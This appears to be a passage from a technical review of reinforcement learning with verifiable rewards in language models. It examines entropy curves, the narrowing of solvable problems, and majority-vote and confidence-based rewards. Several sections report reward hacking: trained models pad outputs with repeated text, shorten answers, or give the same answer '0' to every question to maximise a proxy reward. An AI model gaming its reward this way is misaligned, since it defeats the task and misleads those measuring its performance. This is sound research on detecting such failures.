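Cui and colleagues also reported a regularity that has shaped how people read entropy curves. They trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths or programming, and used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. In each run, accuracy R on held-out problems closely followed

R = −a·exp(H) + b

where H is token entropy and a and b are constants fitted to the run. Most of the movement came early. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps used up 73% of the entropy that the run would lose and delivered 76% of the accuracy it would gain.

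With constants fitted to the first 36 steps, the formula predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models (an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba) over the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point. It also implies that accuracy reaches its maximum at zero entropy. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.9, accuracy is 24% at an entropy of 0.5 nats and 50% at zero. Cui and colleagues conclude that a policy trades entropy for accuracy and stops improving when its entropy runs out.

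A close fit between accuracy and entropy doesn't establish that one limits the other. Accuracy rises quickly while entropy falls quickly, and then both level off. Any two quantities that change this way will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models training as shifting probability towards the strategies with the highest average success. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic checker.) In this model, the same shift raises accuracy and lowers entropy. Assuming that all strategies start out equally likely, Liu derives the relation b − R = a·exp(H/κ), where κ depends on how many strategies are nearly as good as the best one. The formula of Cui and colleagues is the case κ = 1. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate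 version in a different way, under a special learning-rate schedule. Low entropy does not limit accuracy in either derivation.

The more direct test is to hold entropy up and see whether accuracy still improves. Jin and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value of 0.37 nats. Accuracy kept rising. These are some of their final results, averaged over five maths benchmarks:

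| Policy | Final token entropy | Accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Looser upper limit on updates | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% |

If GRPO's gain of 24.6 points is used to fix the constant a, the formula predicts, by a rough calculation, a gain of fewer than 5 points from the drop in entropy under the adaptive bonus. The actual gain was 25 points. Entropy also correlated with accuracy in opposite directions on different tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.89 on a programming benchmark and +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark.

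None of this contradicts the formula within its scope, since Cui and colleagues fitted it to runs without entropy control and warn that it may not be universal. The formula is useful for forecasting such runs, but it doesn't show that entropy sets the limit.

Very low entropy could still do harm, because a policy that never tries an alternative can't learn that it is better. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than plain GRPO did and raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8% to 52.2%. But an ordinary entropy bonus also stabilised entropy without improving performance, and a KL penalty towards the starting model stabilised it but reduced accuracy. Performance seems to depend more on which probabilities a method protects than on how much entropy is left.

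### Six training methods compared

Yu and colleagues studied what kinds of uncertainty six training methods remove. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters for one pass through the same 8,000 problems. The methods were GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO (which uses the model's uncertainty to adjust how much credit each token gets) and GTPO (which limits updates that would increase entropy).

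Besides accuracy, they measured mode retention, the effective number of solution modes after training divided by the number before. For example, retention is 30% if the effective number falls from 4 to 1.2. A language model sorted the solutions by strategy, and people audited its work. The scores below are percentages on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy comes from a single attempt in which the model always picks its most probable token.

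| Policy | Accuracy, 3B | pass@64, 3B | Mode retention, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | pass@64, 7B | Mode retention, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100 | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 72.8 | – | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
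| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

Remaining entropy didn't predict accuracy. Clip-Cov finished its 3B run with some of the lowest entropy and the highest accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training and did slightly worse. Across five benchmarks, Clip-Cov had the best average at 3B and KL-Cov had the best at 7B.

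In the most striking case, GTPO's entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, which looks like a failed run on a dashboard. It still ended at 61.0% and 71.0%, far above the starting models and not far below the other methods. However, pass@64 fell by 7.2 points at 3B and 5.2 points at 7B, and mode retention was the lowest at both sizes. GTPO therefore worked for getting one answer per question, but made it less useful to sample many answers and pick the best.

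Every method lost some variety of strategy, but the loss wasn't always harmful by Yu and colleagues' definition, which requires a drop in pass@k or in performance on unfamiliar problems. At 3B, four of the six methods lost modes and still beat the starting model on pass@64, though only by one to four problems out of 500. Methods that kept more modes tended to have higher pass@64. The two rankings matched exactly among the five 7B policies with a score, but the paper treats this as exploratory because there were so few policies.

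The missing score is for Clip-Cov at 7B, whose accuracy fell to 0.2% by step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Its outputs grew until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every output failed, most groups had no reward spread and Clip-Cov's own rule rarely applied, so little could help the policy recover. The table shows the policy at step 3,600, before the breakdown. The paper gives its accuracy at that step as 72.8% in one place and 60.8% in another, so the figure is uncertain.

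Yu and colleagues also examined which tokens created the pressure towards certainty. In failed attempts, a small group of tokens accounted for most of the positive covariance, whereas in successful attempts it was spread more evenly across tokens. These figures measure how concentrated the pressure was, not its total, so they don't show that failures caused most of the fall in entropy.

The study's main weakness is that it ran each method only once per model size. Small differences between methods could be luck, especially on AIME, a US competition whose yearly sets have 30 problems, so one problem moves the score by 3.3 points. Both models also come from one family, the strategy counts cover a limited set of problems, and nobody measured how much the wording varied within a strategy. The study does show that near-zero entropy can coexist with good accuracy, because GTPO produced both twice,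 but it is too small to establish which method preserves variety best.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

GTPO's loss of pass@64 is a clear example of an effect that researchers have debated since 2025. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces the debate to Yue and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning often raised pass@1 but left pass@k at large k no higher than in the starting model, and sometimes lower. That suggests training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't help it reach new ones. Others replied that longer, carefully controlled training does help it reach new ones, or that pass@k counts lucky answers even when the reasoning is bad.

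Wu and colleagues counted which problems each model could solve at least once, usually in thousands of attempts. A later version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its starting model never did, but lost 175 that the starting model had solved. All eight trained models in their main comparison lost more problems than they gained, although several of the margins were small. On one type of puzzle, which involves counting legs, ProRL was right on 28% of first attempts and the starting model on 4%. After 1,024 attempts, however, the starting model had solved 40% of these puzzles and ProRL 30%. There were exceptions, including a graph-colouring task on which ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts they tried.

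They also followed a DAPO run over 300 steps. Pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Between step 30 and the end, the number of lost problems grew from 22 to 61, while the number of newly solved ones fell from 13 to 5.

A likely mechanism is that the model loses solutions it rarely found at the start before training can reinforce them. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that if a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92% of the time. All eight attempts then receive the same reward, so the model learns nothing about that problem from them. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same weights and can make the rare solution disappear.

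Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with GRPO and tested it on competition problems:

| Policy | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with protected problems | 29.0% | 67.9% | 73.0% |

GRPO seems to have widened the range of problems the model can solve in 64 attempts but slightly narrowed the range it can solve in 256. Part of the dispute therefore depends on the choice of k, the number of attempts. The 0.8-point drop at 256 is also about as large as the variation between runs.

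The last row shows a possible remedy. The starting model first attempts each training problem eight times. If all eight attempts fail, a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model replaces the reward update for that problem. This improved both ends of the curve. In a separate breakdown, plain GRPO cut pass@256 by 39 points on rarely solved problems, while GRPO with this change held it steady. It's hard to know how far to trust that breakdown, because the paper reports 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 among all problems.

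Jin and colleagues found evidence on the other side. Most methods in their experiments raised average pass@64 on maths above the starting model's 68.4%, and GRPO with one update per batch reached 74.4%. But the same GRPO policy fell from 55.3% to 53.2% on programming and instruction following, which the training data didn't cover. Sixty-four attempts may also be too few for the starting model to catch up.

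Cai and colleagues report the largest widening. Across five models, their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Their method combines reinforcement learning with examples from a stronger teacher. In each of three rounds, it picks 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, trains the model on the teacher's solutions to them, and then applies GRPO. The result shows that a few outside examples can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. It also suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning rarely finds such solutions unaided.

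At very large values of k, a model can also reach correct AIME answers by luck. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would almost certainly hit the right one somewhere in 8,192 attempts. A starting model with more varied answers has more chances to do so. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false acceptances can affect their counts with this many attempts. Small losses on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model can no longer solve problems it once could.

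Liu has since tried to settle the question with a theorem. If a model has several strategies, and each is the only one that works on some problems, training can raise pass@1 only by making the model worse at at least one problem. For example, suppose strategy A solves three of four problems, strategy B solves only the fourth, and the model uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%. If training raises A's share to 90%, pass@1 rises to 70%, but success on the fourth problem falls from 50% to 10%. The trained model still has a higher success rate with two attempts per problem (79% against 75%), but a lower one with three (82% against 88%).

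The theorem has exceptions. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it and lose nothing. The same can happen when a strategy is merely good enough on every problem to replace the specialized strategies. Doing worse on some problems also lowers pass@k at large k only if they include the ones that are hardest for the model.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption in Liu's model that matters more for real models: each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each problem, and training only reweights the strategies by changing how often the policy uses each one. A real model might also learn to carry out a strategy with fewer mistakes, which could improve its performance on every problem that depends on that strategy. The proof therefore establishes what losses reweighting must cause, but not how much of real training is reweighting.

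## Training that rewards the model's own confidence

In most of the runs described so far, entropy fell as a side effect of rewarding correct answers. Some methods don't use correct answers. They reward the model for being certain or for giving the same answer repeatedly, so entropy falls by design, whether or not the answers are right.

### Rewards that need no answer key

The most common of these rewards is a majority vote. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer each problem 64 times and treats the most frequent final answer as the label. Outputs that reach that answer earn 1, and the rest earn 0. If the problem is to add the numbers from 1 to 100, this method rewards the correct answer, 5,050, when most outputs reach it, but rewards 5,000 when most outputs make that mistake.

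In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) set the reward for an output to minus its average token entropy, so an output that averages 0.2 nats gets a higher reward than one that averages 0.4.

With that reward, the reward curve is roughly the entropy curve turned upside down, so rising reward and falling entropy are the same observation and can't support each other. A majority-vote reward curve has a similar problem, because the average reward is the share of outputs that agree with the most common answer.

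### The gains reported in 2025

These rewards worked surprisingly well. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test problems without their answers, a method called test-time training. Accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested the same model on problems it hadn't trained on. Accuracy roughly doubled at its peak, and with two of the three training sets, it matched the peak reached by training with correct answers.

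A model might improve on these tests merely by learning to put its answer where the checker looks for it. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore compared their reward with one for correct formatting alone. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.2% | 11.0% |
| Correct format only | 77.4% | 15.6% |
| Random | 77.4% | 15.6% |
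| Majority vote | 82.2% | 17.2% |
| Low entropy | 82.3% | 27.0% |

Formatting explains only part of the gain here. The entropy reward beats a vote on AIME by about three problems out of 30, which is weak evidence that it is the better reward.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, dropped the reward and adjusted the weights directly to lower entropy, using a single problem and ten steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH500. Choosing the problem still required known answers, because the researchers wanted one that the model got right only some of the time. Results varied by up to a factor of two between random seeds. After about step 10, average accuracy fell while entropy kept falling.

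How much a model gains seems to depend on its earlier training. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that rewards of this kind match or beat verified rewards early in training for base models, but do little for models already tuned to follow instructions. But the table above shows a respectable gain for an instruction-tuned model, so the pattern doesn't always hold.

### The sharpening argument

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what majority-vote reward does to a single problem. Suppose each round of training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the policy at the start of that round. The ideal policy then weights each output by exp(r/β), as with the KL penalty discussed earlier. The reward r is 1 for outputs that reach the majority answer and 0 for the rest, so

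new odds of the majority answer = old odds × exp(1/β)

With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of 2.72 per round. A majority share of 0.60 (odds of 1.5) rises to 0.80 after one round (odds of 4.08) and to 0.92 after two (odds of 11.1).

The table continues this for a problem on which the model gives only two answers, one of them right.

| Rounds | Majority share | Answer entropy (nats) | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the majority is wrong |
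|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 97% | 3% |

The second and third columns are the same in both cases because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result, that majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 1 and produces reward hacking if that answer is wrong.

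A real update covers only part of the distance to the round's ideal policy. He and colleagues prove that the majority share still approaches 1 at a geometric rate, on two assumptions. The majority answer must stay the same throughout, and each update must cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance. (Their theorem asks only that the share keep rising. That isn't enough, because a share could rise by ever smaller amounts and level off at 0.70, but the proof uses the stronger condition.)

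At the limit, the policy produces only outputs that reach the majority answer, and it keeps their relative probabilities. Answer entropy is then zero, but token entropy can remain above zero because there can be several ways of reaching that answer.

To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to more than 98% within 50 steps. Their ordinary runs used only eight samples per vote, so the winner could differ from the model's most probable answer by chance. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the less common answer wins outright in 17% of eight-sample votes and ties in another 23%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this sampling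 error from cases where the model's most probable answer is wrong. Larger votes reduce sampling error, but identifying the other kind of error generally requires outside supervision.

The argument also assumes that KL divergence is measured from the latest policy, so the factor applies again each round. If the penalty were tied to the starting model, the factor would apply only once, and with β = 1 the share would stop at 0.80. But penalties used in practice are far weaker. He et al. tried a weight of 0.005, which gives a single factor of e²⁰⁰, enough to allow near certainty. That may be why the penalty delayed failure by only about 40 steps, although they attribute its weak effect to a conflict between the penalty and the reward. Their other runs had no KL penalty.

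He and colleagues sketch a proof for rewards based on confidence instead of votes. The proof covers rewards that rise with an output's probability, which lead the model to make that output even more probable.

### The same model trained with and without answers

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base twice on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, once rewarding agreement with the majority and once rewarding correct answers. They tested both resulting models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, a somewhat easier competition.

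Early on, the majority-vote run matched or beat the other run on all three tests. Entropy fell in both runs, and faster under majority vote. Later, the majority-vote run's reward kept rising while its accuracy on the tests fell. A developer watching only entropy and reward would have thought the run was going well.

The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch settings, the KL penalty and the number of samples per problem, and tried five different rewards. With nearly every combination, the model eventually got worse. A run that combined the most stable settings still failed at around 1,000 steps, about four passes through the data.

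Using more samples per problem made training fail sooner. Runs with 32 samples failed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for a full pass. Larger votes are more reliable, but they also reward the same answer more consistently, including when that answer is wrong.

He and colleagues conclude that failure is inevitable, which goes a little beyond their evidence. One of the five rewards, self-certainty, remained stable for every number of samples they tried, although it brought little improvement. Reward accuracy, the share of outputs whose majority-vote reward equals the reward a correct checker would have given, also varied greatly with the starting model. It fell to nearly zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% throughout for a model of the same size that had already been trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

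The paper suggests using the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, those that took longer to fall below 1% also gained more. The paper defines reward accuracy by comparing each reward with the correct reward, yet it describes this predictor as needing no correct answers.

### Gradual decline, very short answers and repetition

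The five rewards failed in three different ways, and the formulas explain two of them.

- **Gradual decline.** Majority vote and self-certainty got worse slowly. Self-certainty rewards the model for next-token distributions that are far from uniform.
- **Very short answers.** One reward was the probability of the whole output, which is a product over its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an output of 10 tokens earns 0.35 and one of 100 tokens earns 0.00003. The model learned to write very little.
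- **Repetition.** Two rewards averaged uncertainty over tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so padding lowers the average. If 100 tokens of reasoning average 0.3 nats and the model adds 300 repeated tokens at 0.01 nats, the average drops to 0.08 nats with no change in the reasoning.

Output length can help to spot collapse and exploitation, but a steep drop in length can also accompany success. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the easiest MATH-500 problems, average length fell from 2,339 tokens to 624 while accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%.

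### What happens to individual problems

To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH500. They rewarded outputs to which the model assigned a high average log-probability per token. After 100 passes, the model's top answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in what it already preferred.

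Training must do more than this, because accuracy can exceed the share of problems on which the starting model's majority answer was right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a majority-vote accuracy of 66.4% on MATH-500 before Zuo and colleagues trained it, and that its single answers were 83.4% accurate afterward. Something learned on one problem must therefore help on others.

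He et al. trained a model on six problems, one at a time, for which the most highly rewarded output was mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right. These were a favourable choice, though, because they were the two that had become right when the model trained on them alone.

Zuo and colleagues explain differently why training can work even when the majority vote is wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards were. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, two of them agree, and the other six all differ. The label is then wrong, but six outputs still correctly earn 0. This is not very reassuring, because training reinforces only the two matching wrong answers.

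Wilson and colleagues have a better explanation, based on the weight changes that majority-vote and correct rewards would produce from the same outputs. For a single problem, the two changes often differed, but summed over many problems they pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, in all five models. Less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem's own contribution. The combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of 76 problems where the majority was wrong.

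The errors cancelled because they had little in common. Wilson and colleagues flipped 30% of correct rewards at random, and the direction of the update did not change. When they instead flipped the same share by a common rule that favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones, the update lost that direction.

Their comparison leaves out problems on which every sampled answer was wrong, since correct rewards would produce no update there. A majority vote still rewards some answer on those problems, so the agreement may be weaker in a full run. Training with correct answers also gave better final results in their experiments. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that even random rewards can help some models, so the votes may not account for all of the improvement.

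### Why small datasets are safer

Majority-vote training can be stable when the training set contains few problems. He et al. trained on subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more showed reward hacking. Across three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs failed and all of the 512-problem runs did. Test-time training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable and improved accuracy on both AMC and AIME.

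A harsher test used 32 problems for which the most common of 64 answers was wrong. After step 100, none of the majority labels was right and the model was becoming steadily more consistent in its mistakes. The policy was exploiting its reward on the training problems, yet its accuracy on AIME and AMC improved.

He et al. think that a small set of problems leads the model to memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a more precise mechanism. It models the policy's preference on each problem as the sum of a part specific to that problem and a part shared by all of them, such as a general liking for one answer. Each specific part receives 1/N of the training signal, where N is the number of problems, but the shared part receives signal from every problem. With more problems, individual answers therefore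 settle more slowly, while a shared preference grows as fast as before. If the shared preference becomes dominant before the individual answers settle, the policy gives the same answer to every problem.

The critical number of problems is roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the strength of the shared part, so doubling λ cuts the safe number to about a quarter. Simulations closely followed this rule. Ding also trained a small network to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Networks built so that a shared preference would cancel out never collapsed, but adding such a preference back made them collapse.

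This is good evidence for the mechanism in a toy setting, but it doesn't yet allow useful forecasts. Predictions from the untrained network were right 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding also tried a bonus for keeping answers balanced across problems. The bonus stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task. So a policy can give varied answers across problems without responding to the right features of its input.

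### Collapse, exploitation or both?

He and colleagues use "reward hacking" and "model collapse" for much the same event. By this report's definitions, the late stage of these runs is exploitation, because the proxy reward rises while accuracy falls. It may also be collapse, depending on what the policy has lost.

When the model's majority answer to a problem is wrong, training that rewards its confidence leads to both collapse and exploitation. If the policy goes from giving the right answer 40% of the time to 3%, it has mostly lost that answer, and the reward has risen because of the loss. When the majority answer is right, the same process can be convergence. A single run can include problems where the majority is right and problems where it is wrong.

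*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. The model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. It also derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answers 0. Every sample gives the same final answer, so the reward is the maximum, 1.0.

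This is clearly exploitation. It is also collapse, since the final answer no longer depends on the question. But the score understates the model's remaining ability, because correct results still appear in its reasoning. Shafayat and colleagues note that giving the same response to every prompt is optimal under this reward. The model may learn to do that whenever it is easier than learning to solve the problems.

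Measurements of the votes alone can't show which state a policy is in. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the size of the majority on each problem and how often the majority answer changes. A large, stable majority shows that the policy has settled on an answer, but not that the answer is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses an external tool to check answers, so that a common wrong answer can lose the vote. Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when accuracy on them peaks.

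## Steady or rising entropy in a failing model

Entropy fell in most of the runs so far, whether the model was improving or getting worse. Steady entropy doesn't show that a model is healthy either, because the model can keep writing varied text that has little to do with its task. Entropy can also rise because the text is becoming incoherent.

### Reasoning that ignores the prompt

*RAGEN-2* describes agents whose reasoning varied but hardly depended on the task, which Wang and colleagues call template collapse. These agents act over several turns and receive the result of each action. An agent solving a puzzle might write "I should study the layout and plan ahead" in dozens of ways without ever describing the layout in front of it.

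Let X be the prompt, including everything that has happened in the task so far, and let Z be the reasoning that the model writes next. Then

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning pooled across all prompts. H(Z|X), which entropy curves track, is the average entropy of the reasoning for a single prompt. I(X;Z) is the mutual information, or how much the reasoning alone reveals about which prompt it came from.

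Each part can be high or low, which gives four combinations. The figures below, in nats, are for four equally common prompts and a model that samples with equal probability from a few fixed texts.

| State | Texts the model uses | Entropy per prompt | Mutual information | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Four for each prompt, none shared | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Template collapse | The same four for every prompt | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
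| Compressed reasoning | One for each prompt, none shared | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Low-entropy collapse | The same one for every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An entropy curve looks the same for diverse reasoning and template collapse. It also looks the same for the two low-entropy states, even though one of them, compressed reasoning, may be good. For example, the policy may have converged on one sound method for each problem.

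### Matching reasoning to its prompt

Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long texts. Wang and colleagues estimate it from texts that the model has already written during training:

1. Take a batch of prompts and the reasoning texts that the model wrote for each.
2. For each text, calculate how probable the model finds it after every prompt in the batch. The model only processes existing text here, so this step needs no new samples.
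3. Note which prompt makes the text most probable.
4. Count how often that is the prompt the text came from.

If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, matching it to the right prompt succeeds only by chance, which is 1.56% of the time with 64 prompts and 12.5% with the eight per step that most of the training runs used. A score of 15% would therefore be far above chance with 64 prompts but barely above it with eight.

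A second version of the measure subtracts the log of the text's average probability under all the prompts from its log-probability under its own prompt. For a whole text, the difference can't exceed the log of the number of prompts, which is 2.08 nats for eight prompts.

Both versions can give a high score to reasoning that is mostly boilerplate, because a few numbers copied from the prompt make it easy to match. A high score therefore doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, though a low score is good evidence of template collapse. Checking the formatting can't replace the test, because some runs with low scores still produced almost perfectly formatted outputs.

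### How well mutual information predicts success

Wang and colleagues used seven tasks:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes
- FrozenLake, which involves crossing slippery ice
- MetaMathQA, a set of maths questions
- Countdown, an arithmetic game
- SearchQA, which requires searching for answers
- WebShop, a simulated online shop
- DeepCoder, a set of programming problems

Most runs trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for up to 400 steps. In the most closely tracked runs, the mutual-information measure fell well before task success did, while entropy per prompt stayed high.

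They then compared runs with different KL penalties, entropy bonuses and data filters. Task success had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the best of their mutual-information measures, and of −0.11 to −0.14 with the entropy measures.

A correlation of 0.39 is modest, accounting for about 15% of the variation in rank. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, the run with higher mutual information would be more successful in about 63% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlations for entropy are close to zero. Distinguishing −0.14 from zero at the usual 5% level would take about 200 independent runs, so these figures only weakly support the paper's claim that entropy points in the wrong direction. Some of the +0.39 may also come from the filters, which tended to raise both mutual information and success.

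Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that checkpoints with more cumulative entropy had higher test accuracy. But cumulative entropy can only grow during training, and accuracy usually grows too, so the two would tend to correlate even if entropy had no effect. Their comparison between training methods is more informative. On AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate simulated apps, methods whose entropy collapsed early did much worse than methods that kept it steady. Differences in entropy that appeared only in the final steps hardly mattered.

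### Low reward spread as the proposed cause

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which all of the model's attempts earn nearly the same reward. Each update has a part that depends on reward, plus a KL penalty and an entropy bonus that don't. For each prompt, they prove that

size of the reward-driven part ≤ reward spread × typical gradient size

Suppose the reward-driven part has size 9 and the other terms have size 1, or 10% of the total. If reward spread falls to a ninth of its value and the reward-driven part shrinks in proportion, the other terms make up half the total. An entropy bonus encourages variety on each prompt but does not encourage the model to respond differently to different prompts. Wang and colleagues argue that reasoning then drifts towards text that would suit any prompt.

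GRPO complicates this account because it divides advantages by the spread of the rewards. If half of the attempts earn 0.50 and half earn 0.51, they get the same advantages as if they had earned 0 and 1. The reward-driven part therefore stays large, but the division also magnifies any noise in the rewards.

The most direct evidence comes from Sokoban. The researchers sorted prompts by reward variance (the square of reward spread) and trained four models, each on one quarter of the prompts.

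| Prompts used for training | Success | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Success was much higher in the top two rows than in the bottom two, though it did not fall quite as steadily from the first row to the last as the paper describes. Entropy would have been a poor guide to this difference, because it was nearly as high in the last run as in the first, which succeeded about twice as often.

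Other experiments support this. Making movement in FrozenLake more random lowered both mutual information and success. Another experiment used a filter that ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, often 90%. For nine combinations of text-only model and training method, the filter raised average peak success on four tasks by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points. However, GRPO's success on FrozenLake fell by 3 points.

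Training on prompts with low reward spread seems harmful, but it is much less clear that the KL and entropy terms cause the harm. In the paper's plots, mutual information fell in the plain run but stayed stable in runs that used KL or entropy regularisation as a remedy. The paper also proves that a policy that stays close enough to its starting model keeps nearly the same mutual information, so a KL penalty should protect the starting model's input dependence. A simpler explanation is that prompts with low reward spread mostly add noise.

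Mutual information also doesn't always track success. In one Sokoban experiment, the researchers kept every prompt but trained only on the eight best and eight worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. In another, filtering by length produced a high mutual-information measure of 0.91, but success was no better than without a filter and the run later broke down. The measure can help detect template collapse, but it can't replace a held-out score.

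### Two reasons for entropy to rise

Entropy can rise whether a model is improving or getting worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer the rest of the time, so its answer entropy is 0.33 nats. As training makes the right answer more common, entropy rises to 0.69 nats at 50% and then begins to fall. Entropy rises by the same amount if the model instead declines from 90% right to 50% right.

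Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, describe a harmful rise in entropy. They trained agents on household tasks in a text-based game and on shopping tasks in WebShop. Entropy fell at first, as the agents learned the required format for their actions. It then surged, subsided and surged again. During surges, reward often stalled or fell. The agents also repeated sentences more often and selected product attributes that did not appear on the page.

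The proposed explanation is that right and wrong attempts have very similar internal features, so an update that makes a wrong attempt less probable can drag right ones down with it. For a group of attempts, Li and colleagues show that the average log-probability changes in proportion to

Σ Aⱼcⱼ

where Aⱼ is the advantage of attempt j and cⱼ measures how much its gradient overlaps with those of the whole group. Take one right attempt with an advantage of 1 and an overlap of 0.5, and one wrong attempt with an advantage of −1 and an overlap of 0.8. The sum is −0.3, so the two become less probable on average. The lost probability goes to text that the model previously wrote less often, and entropy rises. The attempts then become more varied and interfere with each other less. Right attempts recover and entropy falls, until the attempts are similar enough for the cycle to repeat.

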